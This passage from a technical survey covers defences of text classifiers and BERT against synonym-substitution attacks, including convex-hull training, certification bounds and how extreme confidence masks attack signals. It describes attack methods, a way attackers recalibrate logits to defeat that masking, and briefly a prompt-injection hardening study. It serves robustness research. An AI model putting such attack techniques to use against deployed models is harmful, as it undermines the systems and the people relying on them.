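2. With the model fixed, it takes 10 steps to raise the objective by changing $\hat w$. It uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable.
3. It forms the mixtures from the resulting weights and computes the objective.
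4. With the weights fixed, it uses Adam again to update $\theta$ and $\phi$ to lower the objective.

The entropy doesn't depend on $\theta$ or $\phi$, so the penalty affects only the search in step 2. Ten search steps add about ten forward and backward passes per batch, regardless of the number of substitutes.

The learning rate in the search is 10, which is very large for variables that enter an exponential. Adam's first step changes each variable by roughly the learning rate, however small its gradient. If the weights start out equal, the variables for words with positive estimates rise to about 10 and the others fall to about $-10$, so each word in the first group gets about 485 million times as much weight as each word in the second. In the three-word example, a single step would put almost all the weight on "horrific". The entropy penalty does not affect this first step because entropy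 has zero gradient at equal weights. With these settings, the search may behave more like a series of HotFlip estimates made at every position at once than like a gradual movement through the hull.

### Why every substitute's embedding gets a gradient

Training in a ball adds a perturbation $r$ to the embedding of the original word and treats $r$ as fixed during the update. The gradient therefore reaches only the original word's embedding. In the hull, the perturbed input is built from the embeddings of all the substitutes, so each one receives a share of the gradient in proportion to its weight:

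$$\nabla_{e_{ij}}L=w_{ij}\,g_i .$$

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, half of the gradient goes to "horrific" and the rest to "terrible" and "dreadful". The original word also receives a gradient from the unmodified text. Dong and colleagues argue that spreading the gradient across the substitutes makes the embeddings more robust because each update accounts for every possible substitution.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had made a similar argument for their method, DNE, in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. Training on a discrete attack moves the embedding of only one synonym at a time. This changes its position relative to the others, which they thought makes training slower and less stable. Updating a mixture of the embeddings moves the whole hull together.

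The entropy penalty reduces this advantage. If "horrific" has 98% of the weight, the other two words share the remaining 2% of the gradient, so their embeddings hardly change. Different words will have the most weight in different batches, so all the embeddings may still be trained over time. But with weights this uneven, the updates are much closer to those of an ordinary discrete attack than you would expect from the formula.

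### Other ways to choose the weights

DNE uses the same weighted averages and softmax, but no entropy penalty. It draws the initial weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters determine whether a typical draw is close to a single word or to the average of all the words. It then takes several small gradient steps and trains on the point reached after each one.

Zhou and colleagues also enlarged the hull by adding the synonyms of each synonym, with less than half the expected weight. They needed more than the smallest region that covers the attacker's substitutions because DNE also averages predictions over random mixtures when it classifies a new text. If an attacker has replaced "terrible" with "horrific", those mixtures come from the hull around "horrific", which may barely overlap the one around "terrible".

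*Less is More* (2023) keeps the convex hull but doesn't use the gradient. It gives more weight to substitutes that make the text's wording rarer, measured by the frequency of single words or short word sequences. This weighting doesn't depend on the current model, so the method no longer searches for weaknesses specific to that model.

### The relaxation gap

Points between words can be much worse for a model than the words themselves. Suppose a word and its only synonym have embeddings $-1$ and $+1$, and the correct label's logit is

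$$z=2v^2-1,$$

with the other logit fixed at 0. Both words give $z=1$ and a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.313$, so the model is right on both. Halfway between them, at $v=0$, the logit is $-1$ and the loss is 1.313. The relaxation gap, the difference between the highest loss in the hull and the highest loss on a real sentence, is exactly 1. A search of the hull would report that the model is wrong when it is right on everything an attacker can write.

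The entropy penalty can correct this. At the midpoint both weights are one half, so the entropy is 0.693 and the penalised loss is $1.313-0.693\alpha$. When $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.44, this loss falls below 0.313, and a real word then scores higher than the midpoint.

For $\alpha$ between 1.44 and about 2.92, the midpoint is no longer the highest point but is still a local maximum, so a gradient search that starts near it will stay there. A stronger penalty makes the midpoint a local minimum, so the search moves away from it.

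These thresholds apply to a one-word text and the cross-entropy loss. With the KL term that ASCC uses in training, moving from one of the words to the midpoint gives a divergence of 0.462, or 1.85 after multiplying by $\beta=4$. In a one-word text, the penalty with $\alpha=10$ is 6.93, which is more than enough to favour a real word. But the penalty is averaged over the text, so if the word is one of four and the others have no substitutes, the penalty falls to 1.73. This is below 1.85, so the midpoint is favoured again.

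The same $\alpha$ therefore gives a much weaker penalty per word in a long text. An even mixture of two words adds a penalty of 0.77 in a nine-word sentence but only 0.03 in a 239-word review. Each word also usually has less influence on the prediction in a long text, so the search doesn't necessarily favor mixtures over real words, but a single value of $\alpha$ cannot guarantee that it ends near a real sentence.

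### When the hull is exact

There is no gap if the loss is convex in the embeddings, which means that the loss at a weighted average is never higher than the weighted average of the losses:

$$L\Big(\sum_j w_j e_j\Big)\;\le\;\sum_j w_j L(e_j)\;\le\;\max_j L(e_j).$$

The second inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no mixture can have a higher loss than the worst word. In a longer text, we can apply the argument to each position in turn, replacing each mixture with a real word without lowering the loss.

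A linear classifier meets this condition because its logits are weighted sums of the embeddings and cross-entropy is convex in the logits. The relaxation is of little use there because, with two labels, one can find the worst sentence directly by choosing, at each position, the word that contributes least to the correct label.

For a neural network, whether the highest loss in the hull falls on a real word depends on how the logit curves. Reversing the sign in the example gives $z=1-2v^2$. The words now have a loss of 1.313 and the midpoint has a loss of 0.313, so the highest loss is again on a real word. Networks generally contain curves of both kinds, and ordinary training does not remove the kind that makes the highest loss in the hull exceed the highest loss on a real word.

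One can still limit the size of the gap. Imagine choosing a real word at each position at random, with the weights as probabilities. The average embedding of the resulting sentences is the mixture. If the second derivative of the loss is never below $-M$ in any direction, then

$$L(\hat v)\;\le\;\max_{\hat x\in A(x)}L(\theta,\hat x,y)+\frac M2\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,\lVert e_{ij}-\hat v_i\rVert_2^2 .$$

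The gap is small if the synonyms are close together or the loss curves gently. In the example, $M$ is about 2.92 and each word is at distance 1 from the midpoint, so the formula gives an upper bound of 1.46, while the actual gap is 1. The penalty on second derivatives that Bouri and colleagues proposed for other reasons should therefore tend to make the hull a better approximation. The formula does not cover ReLU networks because their slope changes abruptly at the kinks.

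### How the bounds compare

For a fixed model and a fixed text, the different measures of loss have a definite order:

$$\text{discrete attack}\;\le\;\text{true worst case}\;\le\;\text{exact maximum over the hull}\;\le\;\text{IBP bound}.$$

The hull contains every sentence in the attack set, so the maximum loss over the hull is at least as high as the true worst case, provided the discrete attack uses only permitted words. The box contains the hull, so the same bound holds for the box.

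In the example with $z=2v^2-1$, the hull and the box are both the interval from $-1$ to $1$. If the network computes $v^2$ by multiplying $v$ by itself, IBP's rule for products does not recognise that the two factors are equal and puts the result between $-1$ and 1. The logit could then be as low as $-3$:

| Quantity | Loss |
|---|---|
| Discrete attack | 0.313 |
| True worst case | 0.313 |
| Exact maximum over the hull | 1.313 |
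| IBP bound | 3.049 |

The exact maximum over the hull would be a valid certificate, and often a much tighter one than IBP's bound. In the earlier one-word review with the constant $-1.5$, IBP gave a bound of 0.97, while the hull's maximum is 0.31, the same as the true worst case. But this maximum is difficult to compute for a deep network, and Zhou and colleagues note that certified methods resort to loose interval bounds because propagating a convex hull through the layers is so hard.

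ASCC uses gradient search to approximate the maximum loss over the convex hull, usually ending at a point that is not a sentence. The loss there can't exceed the hull's exact maximum, but it can be above or below the worst-case loss over actual word substitutions, so it isn't a guaranteed bound on that loss in either direction.

The example above shows how it can be too high, with a loss of 1.313 at the midpoint when the true worst case is 0.313. The classifier from the section on attacks, which fails only when the attacker makes two swaps together, shows how it can be too low. Let $a$ and $b$ be the weights on the two substitutes, so they can now take any value from 0 to 1. The logit is

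$$z=2+0.5a+0.5b-4\max(0,\,a+b-1),$$

which makes the loss convex, so there is no relaxation gap. Even so, if the search starts where $a+b$ is less than 1, raising either weight lowers the loss, and an unpenalised gradient search returns to the original text with a loss of 0.127. If it starts where $a+b$ is greater than 1, it finds the true worst case of 1.313. A perfectly tight region does not guarantee a successful search.

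Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, describe ASCC as using gradients to compute "a lower bound on the worst-case loss" in a hull that overapproximates the attack set. This is correct for the worst case over the whole hull, but not for the worst case over real sentences. They also could not certify an ASCC-trained network on any of the test reviews using interval bounds, although checking every sentence showed that the network was robust to one or two substitutions on more than 80% of them.

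*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, has a similar ambiguity. Its method searches for the worst case over some kinds of change, such as duplicated words, and uses interval bounds for others, such as synonyms. Because the search may miss the worst change and the intervals may overestimate its effect, the combined loss can be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss.

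One could easily get a real lower bound on the worst-case loss from ASCC's search by taking the word with the most weight at each position and running the model once on the resulting sentence. The loss on that sentence might be much lower than the loss at the mixture.

### Is the hull a "theoretical optimum"?

Dong and colleagues call the hull a theoretical optimum because it meets all three of their requirements. Geometrically, this is true by definition, since the hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the substitutes. Without the third requirement, convexity, the smallest region would be the set of words itself, which has no relaxation gap. The hull's other points are included only to make the region convex, so the claim depends on how much convexity helps the search.

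Making the region convex gives only limited help in finding the maximum loss. Gradient search finds a maximum easily when the region is convex and the loss is concave, meaning that it has no separate peaks. A neural network's loss is not concave, and when it is convex, so that the hull is exact, it can have a separate peak at every corner. Dong and colleagues want a convex region "whether the objective function is convex or not", but this only lets the search move directly between any two points without leaving the region and makes projection well defined. ASCC doesn't need projection because it uses a softmax.

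The hull is also optimal only for a given list of words and a given set of embeddings. If an attacker uses a synonym that isn't on the list, its embedding will probably lie outside the hull. This could help explain why FreeLB++, which needs no list, withstood TextFooler better than ASCC in Li and colleagues' tests on AG News. Training also changes the embeddings, and therefore the hull. It can lower the objective by making the model's output vary less between synonyms or by moving their embeddings closer together, and the geometric argument doesn't determine which will happen.

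Training with a fast gradient search does not always produce a better model than training on real text. *SecPO* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a large language model, to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. After training with continuous perturbations of the embeddings, attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time across six settings, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of injected texts. These perturbations could produce arbitrary embeddings instead of mixtures of synonyms, so the comparison does not test the convex hull. It is still a reason to judge a relaxation by the robustness of the model it trains, which the three requirements do not measure.

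## What did convex-hull training achieve, and what explains it?

Dong and colleagues tested ASCC in the setting Jia and colleagues had used for IBP, with the same substitution lists, 1,000 randomly chosen IMDB test reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test examples. They tested each model against a genetic attack and PWWS. The genetic attack kept a population of 60 texts for 40 generations and could use only substitutes that passed the language-model filter, which removes 65% of them on average, according to Zhou and colleagues. PWWS had no filter, so it had many more words to choose from, though its search is simpler.

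The results on IMDB were:

| Training | LSTM, unmodified | LSTM, genetic | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, unmodified | CNN, genetic | CNN, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 87.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| $\ell_2$ ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 84.5% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| First-order | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% | 80.3% | 51.2% | 74.1% |
| IBP | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
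| ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

First-order training uses real words chosen by HotFlip's estimate. Dong and colleagues added the KL term to all the adversarial methods, so the term does not explain ASCC's lead. Training the LSTM with ASCC took only about two hours on one GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card.

ASCC's lead over IBP under attack was smaller on SNLI. A model that sums word embeddings scored 76.3% under the genetic attack with ASCC and 75.0% with IBP. Its clean accuracy was lower with ASCC, at 77.2% compared with 79.4% with IBP.

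Dong and colleagues attribute ASCC's success partly to the small size of the hull. When they projected the embeddings onto two dimensions, the hull covered on average 29.2% of the area of the smallest box around the same words, and 8.4% of the area of the smallest ball. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because first-order training uses the smallest region of all, the words themselves, and it did worse than ASCC in every test.

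### A measured 78.2% and a guaranteed 74.2%

With the convolutional network, ASCC reached 78.2% accuracy under the genetic attack and IBP reached 75.0%. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. IBP also certified 74.2% of the reviews, so a stronger attack with the same substitutes could lower its figure by at most 0.8 points. ASCC's figure has no such limit. If a stronger attack fooled the ASCC network on just over 40 more of the 1,000 reviews, its accuracy would fall below the 74.2% certified for IBP.

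The difference between 78.2% and 75.0% is also small for samples of this size. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the two networks were tested on different random samples of reviews, the difference is about 1.7 times its standard error.

PWWS reduced the IBP network's accuracy to 69.5%, which seems to contradict the guarantee of 74.2%. The language-model filter probably explains the discrepancy. Jia and colleagues applied the filter to the substitution sets they used for testing, so their certificates don't cover the additional words available to PWWS. With those words allowed, the network's certified accuracy could be at most 69.5%, because no proof can cover a review that the network misclassifies under attack.

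On the unfiltered lists, ASCC's accuracy under attack exceeds IBP's by more, at 76.2% against 69.5%. ASCC may well be the more robust of the two, but only IBP has a proof of robustness for any of the reviews. When Dong and colleagues removed the filter from the genetic attack, the accuracy of the ASCC-trained LSTM fell from 79.0% to 76.7%.

### How much the entropy penalty helped

Dong and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the strength of the penalty that pushes each mixture towards a real word. These are the results for the convolutional network on IMDB, from a separate set of measurements that differ slightly from the main results:

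| $\alpha$ | Unmodified | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 75.1% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 76.8% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 78.2% | 75.7% |
| 15 | 81.2% | 76.1% | 78.3% |

Without the penalty, the network was much more vulnerable to PWWS. The penalty also raised clean accuracy slightly, which fits the argument for avoiding needlessly difficult points.

Dong and colleagues chose $\alpha=10$ and argued that a larger value makes the search concentrate on sparsity and miss strong perturbations. The results under the genetic attack support this, but accuracy under PWWS was still rising at $\alpha=15$. The lower of the two accuracies is marginally higher at $\alpha=15$ than at $\alpha=10$. On SNLI, the penalty mattered much less, raising accuracy under PWWS from 73.7% to 75.1%.

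### Robust word vectors

Training in the hull can make a model robust by making its later layers less sensitive to the differences between synonyms' embeddings, or by moving those embeddings closer together. To separate the two effects, Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from an ASCC-trained model and trained a new network on top of them with ordinary training on unaltered reviews.

An LSTM with frozen GloVe vectors, a standard set of pretrained embeddings, had 7.9% accuracy under the genetic attack. Using ASCC's embeddings instead raised this to 73.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.5% to 84.1%. Full ASCC training reached 79.0% under attack, so the embeddings alone accounted for 65.5 of the 71.1 points gained over GloVe.

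The embeddings also worked in a different kind of network. When Dong and colleagues moved embeddings trained with an LSTM into a convolutional network, it scored 71.9% under the genetic attack, compared with 8.6% with GloVe. But its clean accuracy was only 78.5%, compared with 84.2% with embeddings from an ASCC-trained convolutional network. Embeddings from first-order training also helped, but less, giving 65.6% for the LSTM and 44.7% for the convolutional network.

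Since the new networks had never trained on a substitution, the most likely explanation is that ASCC had moved synonyms closer together, at least in the directions that affect sentiment. That would make ASCC a softer version of merging all synonyms into one symbol. Dong and colleagues also tried merging, which gave 71.3% accuracy on IMDB both with and without an attack.

That figure is also guaranteed and is higher than the 63.0% that IBP certified for an LSTM. ASCC can do better on ordinary reviews because it doesn't have to treat a whole chain of synonyms alike. It can move each word closer to its neighbours while the ordinary loss keeps the two ends of the chain apart.

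### Why BERT lost so much accuracy

ASCC needs only a layer of word embeddings, so Dong and colleagues could apply it to BERT. BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. The much smaller ASCC-trained LSTM did better than the ASCC-trained BERT, with 79.0% accuracy under attack and 82.5% clean accuracy.

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed that adversarial training makes a pretrained model forget what it learned from its much larger pretraining corpus. They found that the distance between BERT's parameters and their pretrained values kept growing during adversarial training, and was larger when they gave more weight to robustness.

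Their remedy, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model. For each altered review, the model being trained must produce internal features that can be used to pick out the frozen copy's features for the original review from those for other reviews with the same label. Comparing only reviews with the same label avoids pushing positive reviews apart, which would interfere with classification.

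On IMDB, BERT with ordinary adversarial training reached 74.8% accuracy under the genetic attack and 68.3% under PWWS. RIFT raised these to 77.2% and 70.1%. Forgetting therefore seems to be a real problem, but RIFT recovered only about two points, and BERT still did worse under attack than the ASCC-trained LSTM.

BERT can also train in a convex hull without a large loss of clean accuracy. In the experiments of *Less is More*, which followed DNE's implementation rather than ASCC's, BERT kept 92.9% clean accuracy on IMDB and scored 63.4% under the PWWS attack.

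### Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

In *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) drew DNE's random starting weights from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 1 for the original word and each of its synonyms, and 0.5 for each synonym of a synonym. They then took three gradient steps to raise the loss and trained on the mixtures from every step.

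A word's expected weight is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. Suppose a word has eight synonyms, which have 40 further synonyms between them. The original word and its synonyms then have a combined expected weight of $9/(9+20)$, or 31%, so more than two-thirds of a typical starting mixture comes from words the attacker may not use.

To classify a text, DNE draws 16 random mixtures from the smaller hulls around the words it receives and averages the predictions, giving confident ones more weight. With two labels, the weight is the cube of the difference between their probabilities. A prediction of 90% against 10% therefore counts 64 times as much as one of 60% against 40%.

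Zhou and colleagues compared DNE with several other defences, including one that replaces words with random synonyms, both in training and when classifying, and also averages 16 predictions. For an LSTM on IMDB, they found:

| Training | Unmodified | PWWS | Genetic, filtered | Genetic, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 2.5% | 14.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 85.6% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 32.0% |
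| Random synonyms | 88.5% | 71.5% | 56.0% | 35.5% |
| IBP | 76.8% | 72.2% | 64.7% | 64.3% |
| DNE | 87.5% | 84.0% | 84.3% | 82.8% |

Random synonym substitution appeared almost as robust as IBP under PWWS, but the unfiltered genetic attack cut its accuracy in half. This supports the earlier suspicion that random substitution at test time mostly disrupts PWWS's measurements. DNE is also random at test time, but it held up under all three attacks. None of these attacks was designed for a randomised model, so DNE's true robustness could still be considerably lower.

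DNE also worked with BERT. On SNLI, it raised accuracy under the unfiltered genetic attack from 19.9% to 62.7%, while clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.5% to 90.1%.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhou and colleagues removed them one at a time from a convolutional network trained on IMDB:

| Version | PWWS | Genetic, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.4% | 75.4% |
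| Without synonyms of synonyms | 67.2% | 30.4% |
| Without the gradient search | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| Updating only the original word's embedding | 77.2% | 62.6% |
| One mixture at test time instead of 16 | 79.6% | 66.0% |

The wider hull made the largest difference. ASCC still does well without one, probably because it passes the attacker's word to the network unchanged and doesn't have to allow for random mixtures at test time.

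Updating the synonyms' embeddings together added 12.8 points under the genetic attack. This supports the argument by both Zhou and colleagues and Dong and colleagues in favor of mixtures, which is that mixtures train all the substitutes at once. The gradient search added far more, 34.6 points.

Another experiment seems to show that points between words are useful in themselves. Accuracy under the unfiltered genetic attack was 78.2% when training started from evenly distributed random mixtures, but only 54.6% when it started from a randomly chosen real word and then ran the same search.

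There may be a simpler explanation. In the softmax form, every gradient is zero if one word has all the weight, so the search can't change the weights. Depending on how Zhou and colleagues set the starting weights, their experiment may have compared a working search with one that barely changed them.

Their 2020 version also tested starting mixtures at different distances from single words. Reducing the main Dirichlet parameter from 1 to 0.1 puts most of the weight on a few words. With the relative weight of synonyms' synonyms fixed at 0.1, this reduction raised accuracy under PWWS from 80.4% to 81.4% but lowered it under the unfiltered genetic attack from 77.8% to 75.4%. ASCC showed the same pattern when $\alpha$ rose from 10 to 15. These differences are small and may be partly due to chance, but they suggest that no single distance from real words is best against every attack.

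### TextGrad trains on real sentences

One can also use a continuous search without training on its mixtures. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, relaxed the attacker's choices into probabilities and then drew real words from them. For each position $i$, $z_i$ is the probability of changing the word and $u_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing substitute $j$ if it changes. The constraints are

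$$0\le z_i\le 1,\qquad \sum_i z_i\le k,\qquad u_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j u_{ij}=1,$$

where $k$ limits the number of changes. ASCC has no counterpart to $z$, because it may alter every word. TextGrad has to learn where to spend its budget while it is learning which words to use.

Suppose "terrible" has a 50% chance of being replaced and, if it is replaced, a 70% chance of becoming "horrific" and a 30% chance of becoming "dreadful". TextGrad then samples "terrible" 50% of the time, "horrific" 35% of the time and "dreadful" 15% of the time. ASCC would instead feed the network a single blend of the three words' embeddings.

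At each step, TextGrad draws 20 sentences, averages their gradients and uses the result to update the probabilities:

$$\tilde u\leftarrow\Pi\Big(\tilde u-\eta\,\frac1{20}\sum_{r=1}^{20}\nabla_{\tilde u}\,\ell\big(\hat x^{(r)}\big)\Big),$$

and likewise for $z$. Here $\tilde u$ is the full set of substitute probabilities, $\hat x^{(r)}$ is the $r$-th sentence, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ restores the constraints. A random draw has no derivative, so TextGrad computes the gradient at the drawn sentence and applies it to the probabilities that produced it.

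The attack loss $\ell$ is the margin by which the original label leads, or zero if it no longer leads. Hou and colleagues add a penalty for substitutes to which a language model assigns low probability in context. Once a sentence is misclassified, the margin term is zero and the search optimizes only fluency.

On SST-2, TextGrad succeeded against an ordinary BERT model on 93.5% of sentences. A greedy search with the same source of substitutes succeeded on 87.8%. Hou and colleagues then used five TextGrad steps per example to train BERT, and tested it with 20 steps and up to 10 restarts as well as with other attacks:

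| Training | Unmodified | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| ASCC | 87.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 14.7% | 14.6% |
| TextFooler | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| TextGrad | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |

ASCC gave almost no protection here. Hou and colleagues attribute this to training on perturbed embeddings instead of real text, but the choice of substitute words may matter just as much. TextGrad trains on substitutes predicted by BERT, and BERT-Attack and BAE also use BERT to choose theirs. ASCC trains on a list of synonyms that probably omits many of those words.

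TextFooler is a fairer test because it uses counter-fitted neighbours, which are closer to the synonyms ASCC is meant to handle. TextGrad training still scored much higher, at 33.9% against 14.6% for ASCC. However, TextFooler considers 50 neighbours per word, so it too could go well beyond a short list of synonyms.

TextGrad improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy sharply, by 12.7 points. Some of this loss may be due to wrong labels. Hou and colleagues removed antonyms listed in WordNet, but BERT's suggestions can change the meaning in other ways, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that these suggestions often change the label people give.

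### Replacing the gradient with word frequency

All these methods search for the current model's weak points during training. *Less is More* tested whether this search is necessary by keeping the hull but replacing the loss gradient with a rule that does not use the model.

The rule came from a pattern in successful attacks. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already reported that attacks consistently replace words with rarer ones. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found the same tendency in attacks written by people, though the frequency difference was smaller than in four automated attacks.

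*Less is More* extended this to short sequences of words. It counted how often each sequence occurs in the training data and averaged the counts over a text. Six attacks on three kinds of network lowered the average frequency of single words in 91.3% of adversarial examples, and of two-word sequences in 93.5%. A swap can lower the average for two-word sequences without lowering it for single words. In one example, "stunning" replaced the less frequent word "impressed", but the resulting two-word sequences never occurred in the training data.

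Writers tend to use common words, so even a random synonym will usually be rarer than the word it replaces. High percentages like these therefore don't show that attackers benefit from rare wording. A better test in the same study compared random swaps that lowered word frequency with random swaps that raised it, and ordinarily trained models did worse on the swaps that lowered it.

The training method starts from random weights in the hull and moves them towards rarer wording. For a substitute $s$ between the words $l$ and $r$, the two-word version changes the weight by an amount proportional to

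$$-\big[\phi(l,s)+\phi(s,r)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the frequency count. Suppose that "a terrible" and "terrible film" occur 580 times in total, while the corresponding totals are 72 for "dreadful" and 23 for "horrific". In "a terrible film", the rule then takes weight from "terrible" and gives most of it to "horrific". The method adds its own mixtures to the counts during training, so "horrific" becomes less rare and other substitutes get their turn.

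The table gives average accuracy under PWWS, TextFooler and Liu and colleagues' local search, across a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT:

| Direction of the search | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 10.7% | 59.1% |
| Loss gradient | 68.2% | 86.1% |
| Rarer single words | 67.8% | 84.4% |
| Rarer two-word sequences | 69.3% | 85.5% |

The two-word rule came within 1.1 points of the gradient on both datasets and was slightly ahead on IMDB. That lead came mainly from BERT, for which the rule averaged 66.3% and the gradient 62.3%, while the gradient was better for the LSTM. The rule also lowered clean accuracy less on IMDB. The convolutional network scored 87.6% on unmodified reviews after training with the rule and 83.8% with the gradient.

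Much of the benefit of hull training therefore doesn't depend on finding the worst point for the current model. A plausible reason is that hull training updates the embeddings of rare words more often. Ordinary training rarely updates them because the words seldom appear, whereas hull training can update "horrific" whenever a review contains "terrible". Both the gradient and the frequency rule give weight to such rare words, and *Less is More* found that gradient-based training also increased the frequency of rare sequences in the training examples. Updating rare words more often would also explain why ASCC's embeddings kept most of their robustness in new networks.

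The ablation of DNE suggests the opposite, since removing the gradient search lowered accuracy by 34.6 points under the unfiltered genetic attack. Under PWWS, though, accuracy fell by only 7.8 points. *Less is More* did not test its trained models with the genetic attack, and the frequency rule might have done worse against it. DNE's ablation also replaced the search with random mixtures, and preferring rare wording may work much better than choosing at random. When *Less is More* added altered real texts to the AG News training data, choosing swaps that made two-word sequences rarer gave the best accuracy under PWWS. The advantage shrank for longer sequences, because almost any swap makes those rarer and the choice becomes nearly random.

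## Are the measured gains in robustness real?

An attack can fail because no permitted change to the text fools the model, or because the search missed the changes that would. Both kinds of failure count as correct answers in accuracy under attack. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, a convolutional network classified 76.8% of unmodified film reviews correctly, but 44.3% under A2T, 27.6% under BAE and 5.8% under GAversary. GAversary changed more words than the other two, but BAE lowered accuracy more than A2T while changing slightly fewer words.

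Comparing defences is even harder, because a defence can raise accuracy under attack just by disrupting the attack's search. Exhaustive search revealed this effect in HotFlip training on short sentences with typos. For longer texts, researchers have to look for the causes of a gain one at a time.

### How extreme confidence hides errors

Most attacks need several word swaps to change the predicted label, so they need a signal of whether a swap that leaves the label unchanged has brought the text closer to a wrong one. They use the model's probabilities or the gradient of the loss. Raina and colleagues showed that these signals carry almost no useful information when a model is extremely confident, even if it is no more robust than any other model.

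A developer can change a model's confidence by dividing its logits $l_1,\dots,l_C$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{l_k/T}}.$$

A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident, and one above 1 makes it less confident. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted label never changes. For the same reason, as *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out, temperature scaling can't change whether a two-label model gives a text and its paraphrase the same label, as long as the threshold stays at one half.

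Suppose the correct label's logit is 3 higher than the other logit, and each of four available swaps lowers this gap by 0.9. Setting $T=0.05$ multiplies every gap by 20:

| Swaps made | Gap, $T=1$ | Probability of correct label | Gap, $T=0.05$ | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.953 | 60 | 1.0000000 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.891 | 42 | 1.0000000 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.769 | 24 | 1.0000000 |
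| 3 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 6 | 0.9975274 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.354 | −12 | 0.0000061 |

The four swaps fool both versions of the model. But at a gap of 60, the probability differs from 1 by only about $10^{-26}$, and single-precision arithmetic has no number between 0.99999994 and 1. The computer therefore stores exactly 1 for the original text and for the texts with one or two swaps. TextFooler keeps a swap only if it lowers the correct label's probability, so it keeps no swaps and the attack fails.

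Attacks that use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss have the same problem, because when the gap between the logits is 60, both the loss and its gradient are almost zero. Researchers working on images call this gradient masking. An attack that measures the logit gap, as TextGrad does, would still detect the fall from 60 to 42.

Raina and colleagues checked this by ranking the words of each film review by importance, before and after making a model overconfident. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 means the same order. Raina and colleagues describe the signal as noisy. For TextFooler, rounding must have caused the change in order, because with two labels, changing the temperature cannot alter the order of the exact probabilities.

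### Restoring the signal

An attacker who can see the logits can divide them by a temperature of their own (20 in the example), run the search on the rescaled model, and then try the resulting texts on the original one. Raina and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising the average loss on labelled, unaltered texts. This is a standard way to calibrate a model, that is, to make its confidence match how often it is right.

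They tested DeBERTa, a model related to BERT, on short film reviews. These are the results before and after calibration:

| Training | Unmodified | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | PWWS, before | PWWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, confidence raised afterwards | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
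| PGD on embeddings | 88.2% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The second row shows that a measured gain in robustness can be false. The model in that row has the same parameters as the one above it and gives each text the same label as that model does, yet it appeared three times as robust under TextFooler. On AG News, the same change raised an ordinary model's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%.

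A training method can make a model appear robust unintentionally. DDi-AT applies Latorre and colleagues' method of combining gradients at several adversarial inputs to word embeddings. Raina and colleagues traced its apparent robustness to the rescaling of every gradient to length 1 before each update. Without this step, DDi-AT's average confidence on unmodified reviews fell from 99.97% to 96.98%, about the same as after ordinary training. Rescaling probably raises confidence because it gives batches the model already classifies well as much influence as batches it gets wrong, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. The more common practice of shortening only unusually long gradients did not have this effect.

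The illusion can also reverse a comparison between two models. Raina and colleagues tried a version of DDi-AT with a longer search and more perturbed inputs per example. Under PWWS, it scored 31.7% before calibration, about half the score of the version in the table. After calibration, it scored 29.9% and the version in the table scored 23.1%, so the version with the longer search was more robust.

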